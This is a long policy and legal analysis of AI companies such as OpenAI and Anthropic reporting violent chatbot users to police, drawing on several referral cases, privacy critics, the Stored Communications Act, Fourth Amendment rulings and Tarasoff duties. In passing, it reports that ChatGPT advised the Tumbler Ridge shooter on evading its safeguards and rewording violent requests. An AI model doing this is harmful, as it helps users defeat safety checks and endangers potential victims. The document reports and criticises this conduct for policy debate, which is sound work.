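This case is the best evidence for letting companies decide under a high threshold. In the chats, the man named a victim, a weapon, a place and a deadline, so OpenAI could refer him to police without interpreting "imminent" loosely or guessing at what he had left out. The woman was real, and he was already harassing her. Before arresting him, detectives also checked the chats against messages he had sent to another person.

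The case is weaker evidence that a company can judge a user well on its own. OpenAI had the conversation, but the police also needed the woman's screenshots. Reviewers also could not check whether the man owned a gun. If his lawyer is right, he was less dangerous than the conversation suggested, although sending a former girlfriend pictures of guns is frightening whether or not the guns are his. The referral still looks justified, but the case became solid mostly through the work that deputies did after OpenAI handed it over.

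It is also unclear whether OpenAI acted quickly. 박 dates the murder plan to March, and IT之家 also says the threats began soon after the break-up. The sheriff's office received the records around 23 May, only about six days before the arrest. If he first promised in March to kill her by the end of the month, that deadline had passed long before local detectives read about it. If he repeated the threat in May, as he may have, deputies arrested him two days before the new deadline. Someone who wants companies to report sooner could reasonably cite this case too, because the woman may have spent weeks in danger while OpenAI or the FBI had the messages.

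The guilty plea establishes that he stalked and threatened her, but not that he would have killed her. The lenient sentence could mean that prosecutors doubted he would have killed her, or that they thought eight years of supervision would protect her better than a trial.

### Other referrals that led to an arrest

The Brazilian case followed a similar route through the FBI but seems to depend more on the chats. Police arrested the farmer on 19 June 2026 in the countryside around São Gabriel da Palha, in Espírito Santo state. Diário do Nordeste's *ChatGPT* (2026) gives his alleged motive as avoiding child support for his eight-year-old son. Investigators say he looked up poisons and considered hiring a gunman, according to Jornal Pequeno's *Conversas com ChatGPT levam à prisão de pai suspeito de planejar matar* (2026). The conversations took place over two months, according to a report cited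 by Rijo. When he left custody on 13 August, he had to wear an electronic bracelet and stay away from his son.

Diniz (2026) writes in *Ele contou ao ChatGPT que queria matar o filho e foi preso*, an article for BBC News Brasil, that the messages are at the centre of that investigation. Experts in the article question how much such messages can prove and say the whole conversation must be examined. The doubt about proof is a bigger problem in this case than in the Florida one, where a stalking victim could show detectives what the man had sent her.

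In both cases, investigators reportedly received the user's words without ChatGPT's answers. Two cases make an accident less likely, but they don't prove that this is OpenAI's normal practice. The omission undercuts one of the best arguments for leaving the decision to companies, that their reviewers can see everything in context. A user's line about poison may mean something different if the chatbot had just suggested poison for a story than if the user raised the subject unprompted. If OpenAI removes ChatGPT's answers, the police can't check how its reviewers interpreted the user's messages.

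OpenAI also has an interest in leaving ChatGPT's replies out of what it gives investigators, since the published chats in the Tumbler Ridge case damaged the company mainly because of what ChatGPT had written back. It may have had a privacy or technical reason for leaving them out in Florida and Brazil, but a rule that investigators receive both sides of the relevant exchanges would remove the suspicion that it was protecting itself.

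Besides the Brazilian case, OpenAI's October post linked to a report by the Florida television station WPBF about a cyberstalking case in South Palm Beach. This may be the Palm Beach County case, since the town is in that county and the main charge in that case was stalking, but it could be a separate one.

At least one of these examples predates the referrals OpenAI was describing. The company had just given its total for July to September and said that "these referrals" were making a difference. But police arrested the Brazilian farmer in June, so OpenAI must have reported him before the quarter began. The second example also came too early if it is the Palm Beach County case. Some of the 200-odd referrals from the third quarter may well have prevented violence.

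Anthropic's two known referrals, in the Lee County and San Francisco cases, came within six weeks of each other. In *Claude Can't Report You, but Someone at Anthropic Can*, Brinsa (2026) criticises the company for having no published threshold for either referral.

So the public can examine only a few of the two companies' referrals, and those few are probably unrepresentative. Reporters usually learn of a case from an arrest or a court file. When officers visit someone, decide there is no danger and leave, there may be nothing for a reporter to find.

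### Whether anyone outside can check the threshold

IT之家's article, which relayed USA Today's report of 14 August, described OpenAI's referrals to the police as still uncommon. OpenAI made more than 200 that quarter. Referrals can be rare per user and still be far more frequent than journalists suppose, and OpenAI did not publish a figure for the quarter until the end of October.

Nobody could tell from the number alone whether the threshold was high. The April post doesn't list the "structured criteria" that OpenAI's investigators use to rate risk. The company's October post mentions warning signs of violence without defining them, as Bot Mutiny points out, and gives no way to check the referral total independently.

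Publishing more exact wording would help only a little. In June 2025 the Tumbler Ridge account did not meet a test of credible and imminent planning, but OpenAI later said that it would meet a test of imminent and credible risk. Nobody could have predicted those opposite results by comparing the two phrases. Outsiders need examples of how reviewers applied them, preferably including conversations that alarmed a staff member but that the company decided not to refer to police.

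OpenAI responds that its promised Community Safety Report will tell the public more. The report's anonymised examples could be a real improvement, but if they are all successful referrals like the one in Palm Beach County, readers will see only users well above the threshold and learn almost nothing about where it lies.

In February, O'Leary had made a related promise to Canadian ministers that OpenAI would work with their government on how it assesses imminent and credible risk, and on "transparency regarding our reporting to law enforcement". She also offered to help officials and other companies develop best practices for referrals. It is nearly impossible to compare OpenAI with Anthropic from their current policies, and common standards would make it easier.

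The outside specialists who advise OpenAI on hard cases may well improve its decisions, especially when a user is mentally ill. But OpenAI invites them, and their advice does not give the public an independent account of how often the company's decisions are wrong.

A better reason for keeping part of the threshold secret is that users who knew exactly which words prompted a review could avoid them. The Tumbler Ridge shooter got advice on doing this from ChatGPT itself, and OpenAI lists "sophisticated attempts to evade safeguards" among its hardest problems. This risk justifies withholding the settings of OpenAI's detection software and perhaps some of the reviewers' criteria, but not how many referrals went to each country, how many led to an arrest, or how many the police dismissed as harmless, because those figures wouldn't help a would-be attacker.

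In October, OpenAI said that it was still working on "how to recognize warning signs reliably" and on when to intervene. The problem is difficult, but this statement weakens the claim that the company's judgement deserves trust because its staff have seen the conversation. They may have all the relevant messages and still not know what the user will do.

Secrecy also makes it easy for a company to change its threshold without much debate, as OpenAI began to do months before O'Leary described the new criteria. Since the Tumbler Ridge shooting, the pressure on companies has mostly been to report more. A missed attack can bring dozens of lawsuits and a government summons, while a needless police visit is likely to do the company very little harm, because the person visited may never learn who made the report. Companies therefore have good reason to keep calling their threshold high while their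 reviewers refer more and more people.

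## The view that police reports should be rare and checked from outside

Some privacy scholars and civil liberties groups oppose the pressure to report more users. Few of them object to a company calling the police when someone's life is plainly in danger. But they want such calls to stay rare, and they want outsiders to be able to find out how the company chooses whom to report.

### The case for publishing the rules first

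Michael Geist, who teaches internet and privacy law at the University of Ottawa, made this argument in *More Transparency Not Police Reporting* (2026), an opinion piece for The Globe and Mail published soon after the Tumbler Ridge shooting. Debates about regulating chatbots had mostly concerned what chatbots tell people, such as bad medical advice or encouragement of suicide. Geist thinks a duty to report users is very different, because it makes companies watch what people tell the chatbot. He warns that if the standard for reporting is too low, users could face police investigations "or worse".

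He also doubts that such a duty would stop at chatbots. Technology companies carry or store nearly everything people write, so the same reasoning would apply to text messages, emails and documents. In an interview for BetaKit's *OpenAI connection to Tumbler Ridge tragedy puts balance between privacy and public*, he said people would be reluctant to have Google monitor their emails and report on them.

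A chatbot conversation is more like a diary kept in an online document than like an email. The person who receives a threatening email can call the police, but only the storage company could notice a threat in the diary. Most people would still be appalled if the company's staff read diaries and phoned the police. Anyone who wants chatbot companies to report more has to explain why a chatbot is different. The best answer is probably that a chatbot, unlike a diary, can encourage a plan or help with it.

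Geist accepts that, in hindsight, reporting the Tumbler Ridge shooter would have done more good than banning her. But he would judge OpenAI by whether it had a sound process and followed it, and Canadians couldn't judge this because so little of the process was public. Evan Solomon, the minister, had to summon executives to Ottawa to learn what the company's rules were. In *The Law Bytes Podcast, Episode 259* (2026), Geist therefore proposed an AI Transparency Act that would make companies publish their safety policies, including the standard for going further than a ban, and yearly totals of their disclosures to police. If those standards then looked too strict, the government could write uniform ones.

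Publishing the rules would not have led anyone to speak to the shooter, and yearly totals can't show whether a company reported the right people. The proposal would make bad decisions easier to criticise, which may slowly improve later ones.

The Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy, a research centre at McGill University, sees reporting as a last resort that does not change the chatbot's design. The shooter's later chats, which Mother Jones published in September, strengthen that objection. A version of ChatGPT that refused to help her reword violent requests would have been safer whether or not anyone called the police. But even a chatbot that refuses every request cannot stop someone who already has a gun and a plan.

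The Justice Centre for Constitutional Freedoms, a Canadian civil liberties group, worries that companies have incentives to disclose too much. Eric Goldman, a law professor at Santa Clara University, described the same incentive in comments quoted in Common Dreams' *Anthropic Building a 'Pre-Crime' System to Surveil Anti-AI Dissenters, Investigation Shows*. He had some sympathy for Anthropic, which could face heavy liability if it made no report and a crime followed. But he thought that as the public came to hate AI companies more, the companies would feel more pressure to report people, knowing that some of those people "shouldn’t be targeted at all".

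Other critics are more worried about the police. Weinberger, in *Canada Must Not Turn AI Chatbots Into a New Surveillance Frontier*, a post for the AI company Hugging Face, recalls the RCMP's illegal surveillance in the 1970s and asks for high reporting thresholds and more effort to calm users down. The parallel is loose, since the RCMP did its own spying and here a company reads the messages. But it does point to a real gap, because police normally have to persuade a judge before they can get someone's messages, and no judge is involved when a company volunteers them.

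### The San Francisco case

On a Friday afternoon in August 2026, a Claude user wrote that he had bought an AR-15 semi-automatic rifle and named Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as his target. Anthropic notified the San Francisco Police Department at 9 a.m. the following Tuesday and banned the account, according to *Claude Can't Report You, but Someone at Anthropic Can*, which relies on an article in The San Francisco Standard, a local news site. The company told police that the man "was going to kill everyone at Anthropic".

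It then refused to show them the messages, citing internal policy.

The man told the Standard he had been "just fucking around". When the paper published its article on 4 September, nobody had arrested or charged him. An Anthropic spokesperson said the episode was "our safeguards process working as intended". Common Dreams says the call to the police happened the previous year, but this seems mistaken, because the Standard's timeline puts the threat about six weeks before the Lee County messages.

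A man who says he has a rifle and has chosen his target is making an extremely urgent threat. If Anthropic believed him, most of four days was a long time to wait before calling the police. If its reviewers were slow because the messages didn't seem urgent, the grounds for calling the police were weaker than the company's description implied. There may be a more ordinary explanation, such as a flag that nobody read over the weekend. The public doesn't know when the software flagged the messages or when a person first saw them.

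There is a reasonable argument for withholding the messages, since a judge could then have decided whether officers should read them. Anthropic normally requires legal process before it gives a government any user data, and privacy groups usually want companies to insist on that. But Anthropic had already told the police the most damaging thing about the conversation, that it thought the user was planning a mass murder, and officers could not read his messages to see whether they agreed.

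This mattered because Anthropic may have described a broader threat than the messages contained. In the published accounts the man names one target, but Anthropic told the police he would kill everyone. He may have threatened the other employees too, but the police could not check without the messages. A company that makes a referral should probably include the threatening passage and enough of the surrounding conversation to show how the user came to write it.

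### When the company is also the target

Critics can fairly say that Anthropic had a conflict of interest. It employed the people under threat, and it also wrote the rules, ran the software, read the messages and decided that they were serious.

In an article for The American Prospect, the investigative reporter Boguslaw describes the case as part of a wider security effort. Anthropic told The Wall Street Journal in July 2026 that it tracks "concerning behavior over time through a person-of-interest process". The Journal reported that Anthropic's security staff were already following several people involved in incidents the company reported to police. Anthropic also advertised for an intelligence specialist to investigate threats including terrorism, crime and "activism". One of its security managers said in a podcast that it was moving from reacting to incidents towards predicting and preventing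 them, which Boguslaw calls a "pre-crime" approach. Anthropic did not respond to the Prospect's request for comment.

The word "activism" in that list is worrying, because most activism is lawful. But tracking protests near an office is different from searching customers' conversations for critics, and Boguslaw gives no evidence that Anthropic runs such searches. The man in San Francisco was a customer who had written about shooting someone, and the published accounts don't describe him as an activist.

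People in the industry have also faced real threats. Days after the August messages, security guards in Anthropic's lobby stopped a man who said that an executive would be killed. OpenAI had locked down its San Francisco offices in late 2025 over an alleged threat to its staff. Brinsa's *Claude Can't Report You* criticises Anthropic's secrecy but does not argue that the company should have stayed quiet about either the San Francisco or the Lee County user.

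People often report threats made against them, and nobody expects them to be neutral, because that is the job of the police. This arrangement works badly if the police can't see the evidence. It is even stranger when the alleged victim holds a large archive of other people's private writing and sets the rules for searching it.

Those rules are broad. Constantin (2026), in *‘You are never truly anonymous’*, quotes an Anthropic privacy policy that took effect on 10 September, a few weeks after the San Francisco referral. The policy lets the company share personal data with police when it believes in good faith that this is reasonably necessary to "prevent serious harm to any person or to property". The quoted words do not require the harm to be imminent, and "property" presumably includes Anthropic's own buildings. One modest remedy would be for someone outside the company to read the conversation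 whenever the supposed target is the company or its staff.

### The threat from Namyangju

A few months later, Anthropic reported another threat against itself. On 24 November 2026, a man in his forties in Namyangju, a city near Seoul, lost his temper with Claude over its answers. He threatened to come to the company's headquarters and blow it up, and to send explosives by freight, according to the Korean news report *앤트로픽 AI 쓰다가⋯남양주 살던 40대, 美 FBI에 정보 넘어간 사연은?* (김, 2026). Anthropic gave his message and user information to the FBI, which asked the South Korean police for help.

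The police traced him through his IP address, the number that identifies an internet connection. At about 11 a.m. on 2 December, officers went to his flat while a tactical unit stood by. They found no explosives. He told them he had been angry and had sworn at the chatbot as a joke, and they decided he was not dangerous.

New Vision's *Police raid South Korean man's home over threat to Claude AI chatbot* (2026) reported that police told AFP they had closed the case. Police had not opened a formal criminal case against the man, according to the Chinese newspaper 环球时报's *韩国男子与Claude聊天扬言炸Anthropic公司，惊动FBI* (2026), which cites the South Korean daily Kyunghyang Shinmun.

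The police visit came nearly eight days after the man typed the bomb threat. That was too late to be much use in an emergency, since a real parcel could have been on its way for a week. The visit still brought a tactical unit to the home of someone who had been rude to a chatbot. The police could hardly have ignored a message from the FBI about explosives, and a supporter of reporting could say that the system worked because they checked the threat, found nothing and left without charging anyone.

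Anthropic handed over the message in this case. Its refusal in San Francisco may therefore have depended on the circumstances, or the company may have changed its practice between the two cases.

The FBI and the Korean police both handled the case before any officer reached the door, and neither stopped it. This casts doubt on the hope that the police will filter out a company's weaker referrals. The police have much the same reason as the company to err on the side of acting, because an officer who ignores a bomb threat that turns out to be real will be in serious trouble, while one who visits a harmless man loses only a few hours.

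Three of Anthropic's referrals to the police are publicly known. In two of them the police are not known to have arrested anyone, and both of those were about threats to Anthropic. Three cases are too few to show a pattern, and there may be others. Companies may be right to take such threats seriously, since their staff know the building, the executives and any earlier incidents. It would still be useful to know whether Anthropic applies the same threshold for reporting when the threat is against a stranger.

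### What a police visit can cost

No published account describes police injuring or killing anyone because of a chatbot referral. The most serious fears are based on other kinds of police visits, where the danger is well documented.

In June 2020 a police officer in Edmundston, New Brunswick, shot and killed Chantel Moore, 26, during a wellness check. The officer said she had come towards him with a knife, and prosecutors did not charge him. Referring a user to police over a violent message could be more dangerous than a wellness check, because officers arrive believing the person wants to kill someone and may be armed. If the user is psychotic or suicidal, armed police at the door may frighten them into doing something the officers mistake for an attack.

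Al-Sibai raised the danger of swatting when OpenAI disclosed its policy. In December 2017 a man in Los Angeles called the police in Wichita, Kansas, with an invented story about a killing and hostages. Officers went to the address he gave, and one shot dead Andrew Finch, an unarmed 28-year-old who had nothing to do with the call. Doing the same through a chatbot would be harder than making a phone call, because the hoaxer would have to get past the company's reviewers. But the reviewers see only text and account details, and a hoaxer can invent both.

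A mistaken report can also do lasting harm without violence. In 2021 a father in San Francisco photographed his toddler's swollen groin because a nurse had asked for pictures before a video appointment. Google's software flagged the images, and the company reported him for suspected child abuse through the clearing house that now receives OpenAI's child-safety reports. The police searched his Google data and found that he had committed no crime, but Google still refused to restore his account. Software, human review and an outside clearing house had all failed to catch the mistake before the report reached the police.

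A report can harm users even when the police clear them. The Namyangju man's outburst made the news in several countries, though the reports didn't name him. A visit may also alarm relatives, employers or neighbours, who see the police arrive but never hear that the police found nothing. Users who learn that a company reported them may stop telling chatbots, or anyone else, that they are having violent thoughts.

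OpenAI has itself expressed concern about "over-enforcement", particularly for young people, who may write shocking things to see what happens and who depend on adults to tell a bad joke from a plan. The company used this concern to explain why it had not reported the Tumbler Ridge shooter, so critics have reason to be suspicious of it. The concern is still sensible, because a needless police visit to a fifteen-year-old could affect how the school and family treat the child for years.

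### What companies could do instead

Critics of police reporting suggest several other ways to respond to a worrying user, some of which companies already use. There is very little evidence on how well any of them prevents violence.

The mildest response is for the chatbot to calm the user down. The man in Namyangju was angry about Claude's answers, and he might have taken back his threat if Claude had asked whether he meant it. A determined attacker could lie, so a retraction shouldn't settle a serious case, but it would give human reviewers useful information. The Tumbler Ridge shooter got around ChatGPT's refusals, which is a reason not to rely on this approach.

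OpenAI's plan to let ChatGPT end a fixated user's chats, and then pause the account, is too new for published results. It may interrupt someone who is working himself into a rage or, like a ban, send him to another chatbot. OpenAI could provide some evidence by publishing how many users return to the same subject after a pause, though it couldn't see what they did elsewhere.

Alerts to parents have an advantage over referrals to police, because a parent usually knows whether a teenager is writing a horror story and can lock away a gun without a warrant. But alerts depend on the parent being willing and able to act, and being safe from the teenager. The first people the Tumbler Ridge shooter killed were her mother and half-brother.

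The trusted contact feature that OpenAI planned for adults is better suited to preventing suicide than violence towards others. People who fear their own low moods may well name a friend to call, but someone planning to kill a former girlfriend has little reason to name anyone who would warn her.

There is better evidence for crisis services, though it comes from emergency calls rather than chatbots. Since 2020 Denver has sent mental health clinicians and paramedics, without police, to some calls about people in distress. In 2022 Thomas Dee and Jaymes Pyne of Stanford University found that reports of minor crimes fell by about a third in the areas the programme served, and they saw no sign of a rise in violent crime. This suggests that police officers are not always necessary when someone is in crisis. But Denver's teams only handle calls that involve no weapon or threat of violence, so a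 user who claims to have bought a rifle would probably not qualify. The finding is more relevant to users whom reviewers consider distressed but not very threatening.

Published thresholds, outside audits and appeals would help people find and correct a company's mistakes. Brinsa complains that Anthropic does not say who decides to call the police, how quickly, or what happens to conversations that fall short of the threshold. An auditor could read samples of the conversations that reviewers referred and those they dismissed, then ask the police what they found. Without the police's findings, the company may never learn that a user it reported was harmless, and its reviewers will go on making the same mistake.

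Appeals do correct some errors, as when Anthropic users got their bans overturned. But the company that imposed the ban also decides the appeal, and the user may not know there is a police report to dispute as well. Companies could tell users about the report once the police have closed the case, unless doing so would put someone in danger.

An outside check before the referral would help the user more than an audit months later. When danger is minutes away, the company should call the police at once. But some cases leave time for a check. The San Francisco police heard about the rifle after most of four days, and the Korean police reached the man's door after eight. Judges in many places already take urgent warrant applications at night, and an independent reviewer on call could read a short conversation within the hour. The reviewer would need to be accountable for needless referrals as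 well as missed attacks, or she would have the same reason as everyone else to pass the case on.

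## What the law lets companies disclose, and what it may come to require

US federal law lets a chatbot company tell the police about a dangerous user but does not require it to. The permission comes from an exception in a 1986 privacy statute, and lawyers disagree about whether the statute covers chatbots. Victims' families are asking courts to recognise a duty to report. Canada's Parliament is considering a bill that would impose a partial duty. The European Union already has a reporting duty, but it is unclear whether that duty applies to ChatGPT.

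### The US emergency exception

The Stored Communications Act prohibits a company that offers an "electronic communication service" to the public from knowingly disclosing the contents of messages it holds in electronic storage. A similar rule applies to a "remote computing service". The Congressional Research Service's *Overview of Governmental Action Under the Stored Communications Act (SCA)* gives email providers and social media platforms as examples of the first, and cloud computing companies as examples of the second.

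The emergency exception, section 2702(b)(8), allows a company to give the contents of messages to a "governmental entity" if the company believes in good faith that an emergency involving danger of death or serious physical injury to any person requires disclosure without delay. The messages must relate to the emergency.

Congress loosened this test in 2002. The 2001 version required a company to "reasonably" believe in an "immediate" danger, but the new one required only a good-faith belief and dropped the word "immediate". A company that honestly misjudges a user therefore has a good chance of staying within the law, and another section of the Act gives companies a complete defence if they relied on the Act in good faith. In 2017 a federal appeals court upheld the dismissal of a suit against Verizon, which had released a customer's phone records after a detective certified an emergency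 on a form. A company that refers a user to police has no such form to rely on, because it decides for itself that there is an emergency.

Good faith still requires the company to believe that there is an emergency. In June 2025 OpenAI's leaders concluded that the Tumbler Ridge user was not planning anything credible or imminent. If they believed this, they could hardly have used this exception to report her, although the employees who wanted to call the police could have. OpenAI's newer criteria allow a referral even when the user has named no target, means or time, but the less imminent the danger, the harder it is to argue that the police need the messages "without delay".

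The same words don't fit the San Francisco case well, because Anthropic took nearly four days to call the police, though the delay doesn't prove bad faith. Anthropic described the threat but withheld the messages themselves. The Act defines "contents" to include information about the substance of a message, so disclosing a summary also requires an exception.

The exception covers only disclosures to government. A company can't use it to send a man's messages to the former girlfriend he is threatening, even though she may need the warning most. However, the Act lets a company give private parties records other than the contents of messages, such as a customer's name.

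The Act also defines "governmental entity" as a federal, state or local agency in the United States. On its face, the emergency exception therefore doesn't allow a company to send messages straight to the RCMP or the Brazilian police. This may be why the Brazilian and Namyangju referrals went through the FBI, though neither company has given that as the reason. OpenAI could still have raised the alarm about Tumbler Ridge by telling the FBI. But if the direct contact that O'Leary promised Canadian police included the contents of a chat, a different part of the Act would have to permit it.

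### Consent and the company's own property

The Act also allows disclosure with the user's lawful consent, which companies can try to obtain through their terms of service. Anthropic's privacy policy is broader than the emergency exception in section 2702(b)(8), since it mentions harm to property and does not require urgency. If accepting the policy counts as consent, Anthropic can report much more than the exception allows.

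A general clause probably does not always count as consent. In 2013 a federal judge in California refused to dismiss a case about Google's scanning of Gmail messages for advertising. Google argued that users had agreed to the scanning, but the judge found that its policies had not clearly told them about it. The case concerned a different statute, the Wiretap Act, and was at an early stage. Still, a chatbot company would have a stronger case if it told users plainly that staff may read violent messages and send them to the police than if it referred vaguely to protecting safety.

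Another exception allows disclosures necessary to protect the provider's own "rights or property". It could cover a threat to blow up Anthropic's headquarters, but it would not cover a threat against a stranger. So the law may give companies slightly more freedom to report threats against themselves, which critics already suspect them of reporting too readily.

### Whether the Act covers chatbots

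Riana Pfefferkorn, who writes on digital privacy law at Stanford, thinks the Act clearly covers chatbot conversations. In *Applying Federal Digital Communications Privacy Law to Hosted AI Models* (2026), she points out that courts have treated the data passing between a person and a website as electronic communications for over twenty years, even though a computer is on the other end. Courts have also treated search queries as contents. She reads the Act as protecting both the user's prompts and the chatbot's answers as contents. Rick Salgado and Stephanie Pell, two surveillance law specialists she cites, reach a similar view from the Act's legislative history.

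It is harder to show that the Act covers a chatbot company than that it protects the messages. A business does not become a communications provider just because people send it messages. In the early 2000s federal courts rejected claims that Amazon and the airline JetBlue, which ran websites but mainly sold books and flights, were providers. A chatbot company can argue that it, like Amazon, is the recipient of its users' messages, and the Act lets a recipient disclose what it receives. But ChatGPT's service is the exchange of messages itself, and a user may spend hours a day writing to it.

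Under the U.S. Code, the rule for remote computing services applies to messages that the company holds "solely for the purpose of providing storage or computer processing services" and has no authority to read for any other service. Chatbot companies may not meet these conditions, because they may use some conversations to train models and their staff read others to enforce the companies' rules. A court could treat safety review as part of running the service, but training a future product on the messages is harder to describe as storage or processing for the customer.

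Most of the lawyers who have written about this think the Act probably covers AI chatbots. Panellists at an event described by Perkins Coie, a law firm, agreed that many AI chatbots probably meet both definitions. An article in Colorado Lawyer argues that the Act probably stops people from using civil subpoenas to get chats from OpenAI. Pervaiz (2026) examines how the definitions, which are almost forty years old, apply to AI services.

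The federal government seems to agree, at least in one affidavit. The affidavit supported a search warrant for a ChatGPT user's data and cited the Act's rules for obtaining stored messages. Pfefferkorn reads this as close to a concession, but admits that the agent may have copied the wording from an email warrant.

If the Act does not apply, a company could send chats to the police without believing that anyone was in danger. US consumer law, which forbids deceiving customers, would still hold the company to its own promises to some extent, and state privacy laws might apply. But OpenAI's practice of demanding a warrant before it gives police the contents of chats would rest mainly on its own policy, which it can change. People who want fewer police reports therefore have good reason to hope courts find that the Act covers chatbots.

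### The duty to report child abuse material

American law treats child sexual abuse material differently, requiring a provider that actually knows of an apparent offence to report it to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children as soon as reasonably possible. A large provider that knowingly and wilfully fails to do so faces a fine of up to $850,000 the first time and up to $1 million after that. The Stored Communications Act has a separate exception for these reports, so the provider doesn't need to decide whether there is an emergency.

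The difference exists partly because an abuse image is usually illegal whatever the sender meant by it, and a reviewer can often recognise one without knowing anything about the person. A message about shooting someone may be a threat or a line of dialogue, and the reviewer has to guess what will happen next. But child-safety reports can also go wrong when context is missing, as in the case of the father in San Francisco who photographed his son for a doctor.

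The child abuse law expressly does not require providers to monitor their users or scan their messages. Companies choose to scan, and their duty to report begins when they find something. Congress had a constitutional reason for not requiring scans.

### Why a company's own search is usually lawful

The Fourth Amendment protects people from unreasonable searches by the government, but it does not restrict a private company acting for its own purposes. In *United States v. Jacobsen* (1984), Federal Express employees opened a damaged package, found bags of white powder and called federal agents. The Supreme Court held that the agents could look again at what the employees had already seen, because doing so invaded no further privacy. The employees' search did not entitle the agents to look through anything else.

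This limit on the police has caused most of the trouble in child-safety cases. In *United States v. Ackerman* (2016), AOL's software matched one image attached to an email with a known abuse image. AOL sent the email to the national center, where an analyst opened the message and all four attachments. Neil Gorsuch, now a Supreme Court justice, wrote the federal appeals court's opinion, which held that the center was a government entity or agent and had searched further than AOL did.

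Courts disagree about whether police need a warrant to open files that a company's software has flagged but no employee has viewed. In *United States v. Wilson* (2021), Google's software matched four of a user's files to known images, and Google reported him without an employee opening them. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, held that the officer needed a warrant to open them. In *United States v. Miller* (2020), the Sixth Circuit had allowed a very similar search without a warrant, reasoning that a match with a known image left almost no doubt about what the officer would see.

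Human review therefore matters legally as well as practically. A classifier that labels a conversation "violent" gives far less certainty than a match with a known image. If an employee has read the conversation, the police can probably read it without a warrant. But if OpenAI attached months of messages that nobody there had read, *Ackerman* suggests that officers might need a warrant to read those. In the Palm Beach County case, deputies received two months of the man's messages. It isn't clear from the published accounts whether OpenAI's reviewers had read all of them, and he pleaded guilty, so no trial court had to decide whether the deputies needed a warrant.

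Police can search without a warrant when waiting would endanger someone's life. They can also argue that the user had no reasonable expectation of privacy, since the company had told him it might read and report his messages. Perkins Coie's panellists thought a chatbot's design could affect the user's claim to privacy, which may be weaker if his data passes through several outside plug-ins than if he writes to a single company.

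### When scanning becomes a government search

A private company can become an agent of the state if the government directs or strongly encourages its search. The leading case, *Skinner v. Railway Labor Executives' Association* (1989), concerned drug and alcohol tests for railway workers. Federal rules required some of the tests and only permitted others, but the Supreme Court applied the Fourth Amendment to both kinds. It noted that the government had removed legal obstacles to the optional tests, made clear that it wanted them and claimed a right to the results. The court then upheld the testing as reasonable, mainly because drunk train crews endanger the public.

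Courts have so far refused to extend this reasoning to providers that must report abuse images. In *United States v. Stevenson* (2013), an appeals court held that AOL's duty to report what it found did not make its voluntary scanning a government search. In *United States v. Rosenow* (2022), the Ninth Circuit ruled similarly on Yahoo and Facebook. Yahoo had been in regular contact with law enforcement about the suspects, but the court accepted that both companies had their own business reasons for keeping child exploitation off their services.

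OpenAI and Anthropic have similar reasons of their own to look for violent users, so their present scanning probably counts as a private search. If a law instead ordered every chatbot company to scan for planned violence and send the results to the police, courts might well treat the scanning as a government search of hundreds of millions of people, nearly all of whom had done nothing suspicious. The government could defend the law on public safety grounds, as it did in *Skinner*. But in *Ferguson v. City of Charleston* (2001), the Supreme Court rejected a programme in which a public hospital tested pregnant patients for cocaine and gave the results to police, because its immediate purpose was to produce evidence for law enforcement.

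Such a law could also weaken the case against a person who planned an attack, even if it helped the police prevent the attack. A court that found the search unconstitutional might exclude the messages from the trial, along with other evidence the police found because of them.

### American proposals for a reporting duty

Congress could avoid much of this by copying the child abuse law and requiring reports only when a company already knows of a threat. It has considered the idea for other online services. After the San Bernardino attack of December 2015, Senators Dianne Feinstein and Richard Burr proposed requiring technology companies to report any terrorist activity they learned about. In 2020 Senators Joe Manchin and John Cornyn introduced the See Something, Say Something Online Act, which would have required reports to the Justice Department about suspected terrorism, violent crime and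 serious drug offences. Neither proposal became law.

The states' early chatbot laws focus mainly on users who may harm themselves. A California law of 2025 requires companies that run companion chatbots to have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts. From July 2027 they must also tell the state's suicide prevention office how often they directed users to crisis services. New York requires a similar procedure. Neither law requires a company to report a user who is planning to kill someone else.

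If the Stored Communications Act covers chatbots, a state cannot order companies to send police every alarming conversation, because the Act's exceptions would not permit companies to disclose many of them. A state could require a report where the emergency exception already permits one. Congress would probably have to add an exception for anything much broader, as it did for child abuse reports.

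If a company has to report only what it knows about, it can avoid that duty by not scanning users' messages. OpenAI would probably not stop scanning altogether, since it also has to protect its reputation and defend itself in court, but a smaller company might decide that scanning messages creates more legal risk than ignoring them.

### Tarasoff and the duty to warn

Courts can also create a duty without legislation. In 1969 Prosenjit Poddar, a patient at a University of California clinic, told his therapist that he intended to kill Tatiana Tarasoff. The therapist told the campus police, who held Poddar briefly and let him go (Fortune, 2026). *Tarasoff Meets the AI Age* (Lior, 2026) reports that the police found him rational and had him promise to stay away from her. Nobody warned Tarasoff, and Poddar killed her.

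Her parents sued, and in 1976 the California Supreme Court ruled that therapists must take reasonable care to protect an identifiable person when they know, or by the standards of their profession should know, that a patient poses a serious danger of violence. The court accepted that confidentiality was important but held that "the protective privilege ends where the public peril begins". American law does not normally make one person responsible for controlling another, but the court found an exception in the special relationship between therapist and patient.

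The therapist in *Tarasoff* had called the police, and the court still allowed the claim against the clinic's therapists to proceed. If chatbot companies had a similar duty, reporting a user to the police might not satisfy it, especially if the police did nothing and the company knew the victim's name. The court did not impose the duty on the campus police, because they had no special relationship with Poddar or Tarasoff. By that reasoning, hearing about a danger does not by itself create the duty.

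California later wrote the rule into a statute, which since 2013 has referred to a duty to protect. Therapists can meet this duty by making reasonable efforts to notify both the victim and the police. Lior, a law professor at Drexel University, counts 29 states that require therapists to warn or protect, 17 that only permit it, and four that recognise no such duty.

### How far the duty carries over

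A chatbot company doesn't examine its users, treat them or agree to look after them. It may know a user only through an email address and a long string of messages. In *Dyroff v. Ultimate Software Group* (2019), the Ninth Circuit held that a social networking site owed no duty to a user who died after taking drugs he had bought from someone he met there. The site's recommendations and notifications worked the same way whatever people discussed, and the court held that they had not created the risk to him.

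ChatGPT's role can be much more active, because it writes the replies. If it helped a user plan an attack, the victims could argue that OpenAI had increased the danger. They might not need to show a special relationship, since people generally have to take care not to create risks for others. But this argument depends on what the chatbot wrote, so it would do little for a victim whose attacker announced his plan to a chatbot that refused to discuss it and told him to get help.

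Lior thinks a narrow version of the duty should extend to AI companies. She argues it may even fit them more easily than therapists, because a therapist who warns a victim breaks a professional promise of secrecy and a chatbot company has made no comparable promise. That is true under current law, but a person who tells ChatGPT things he would tell a therapist may expect much the same discretion, and Altman has argued that such conversations should get it.

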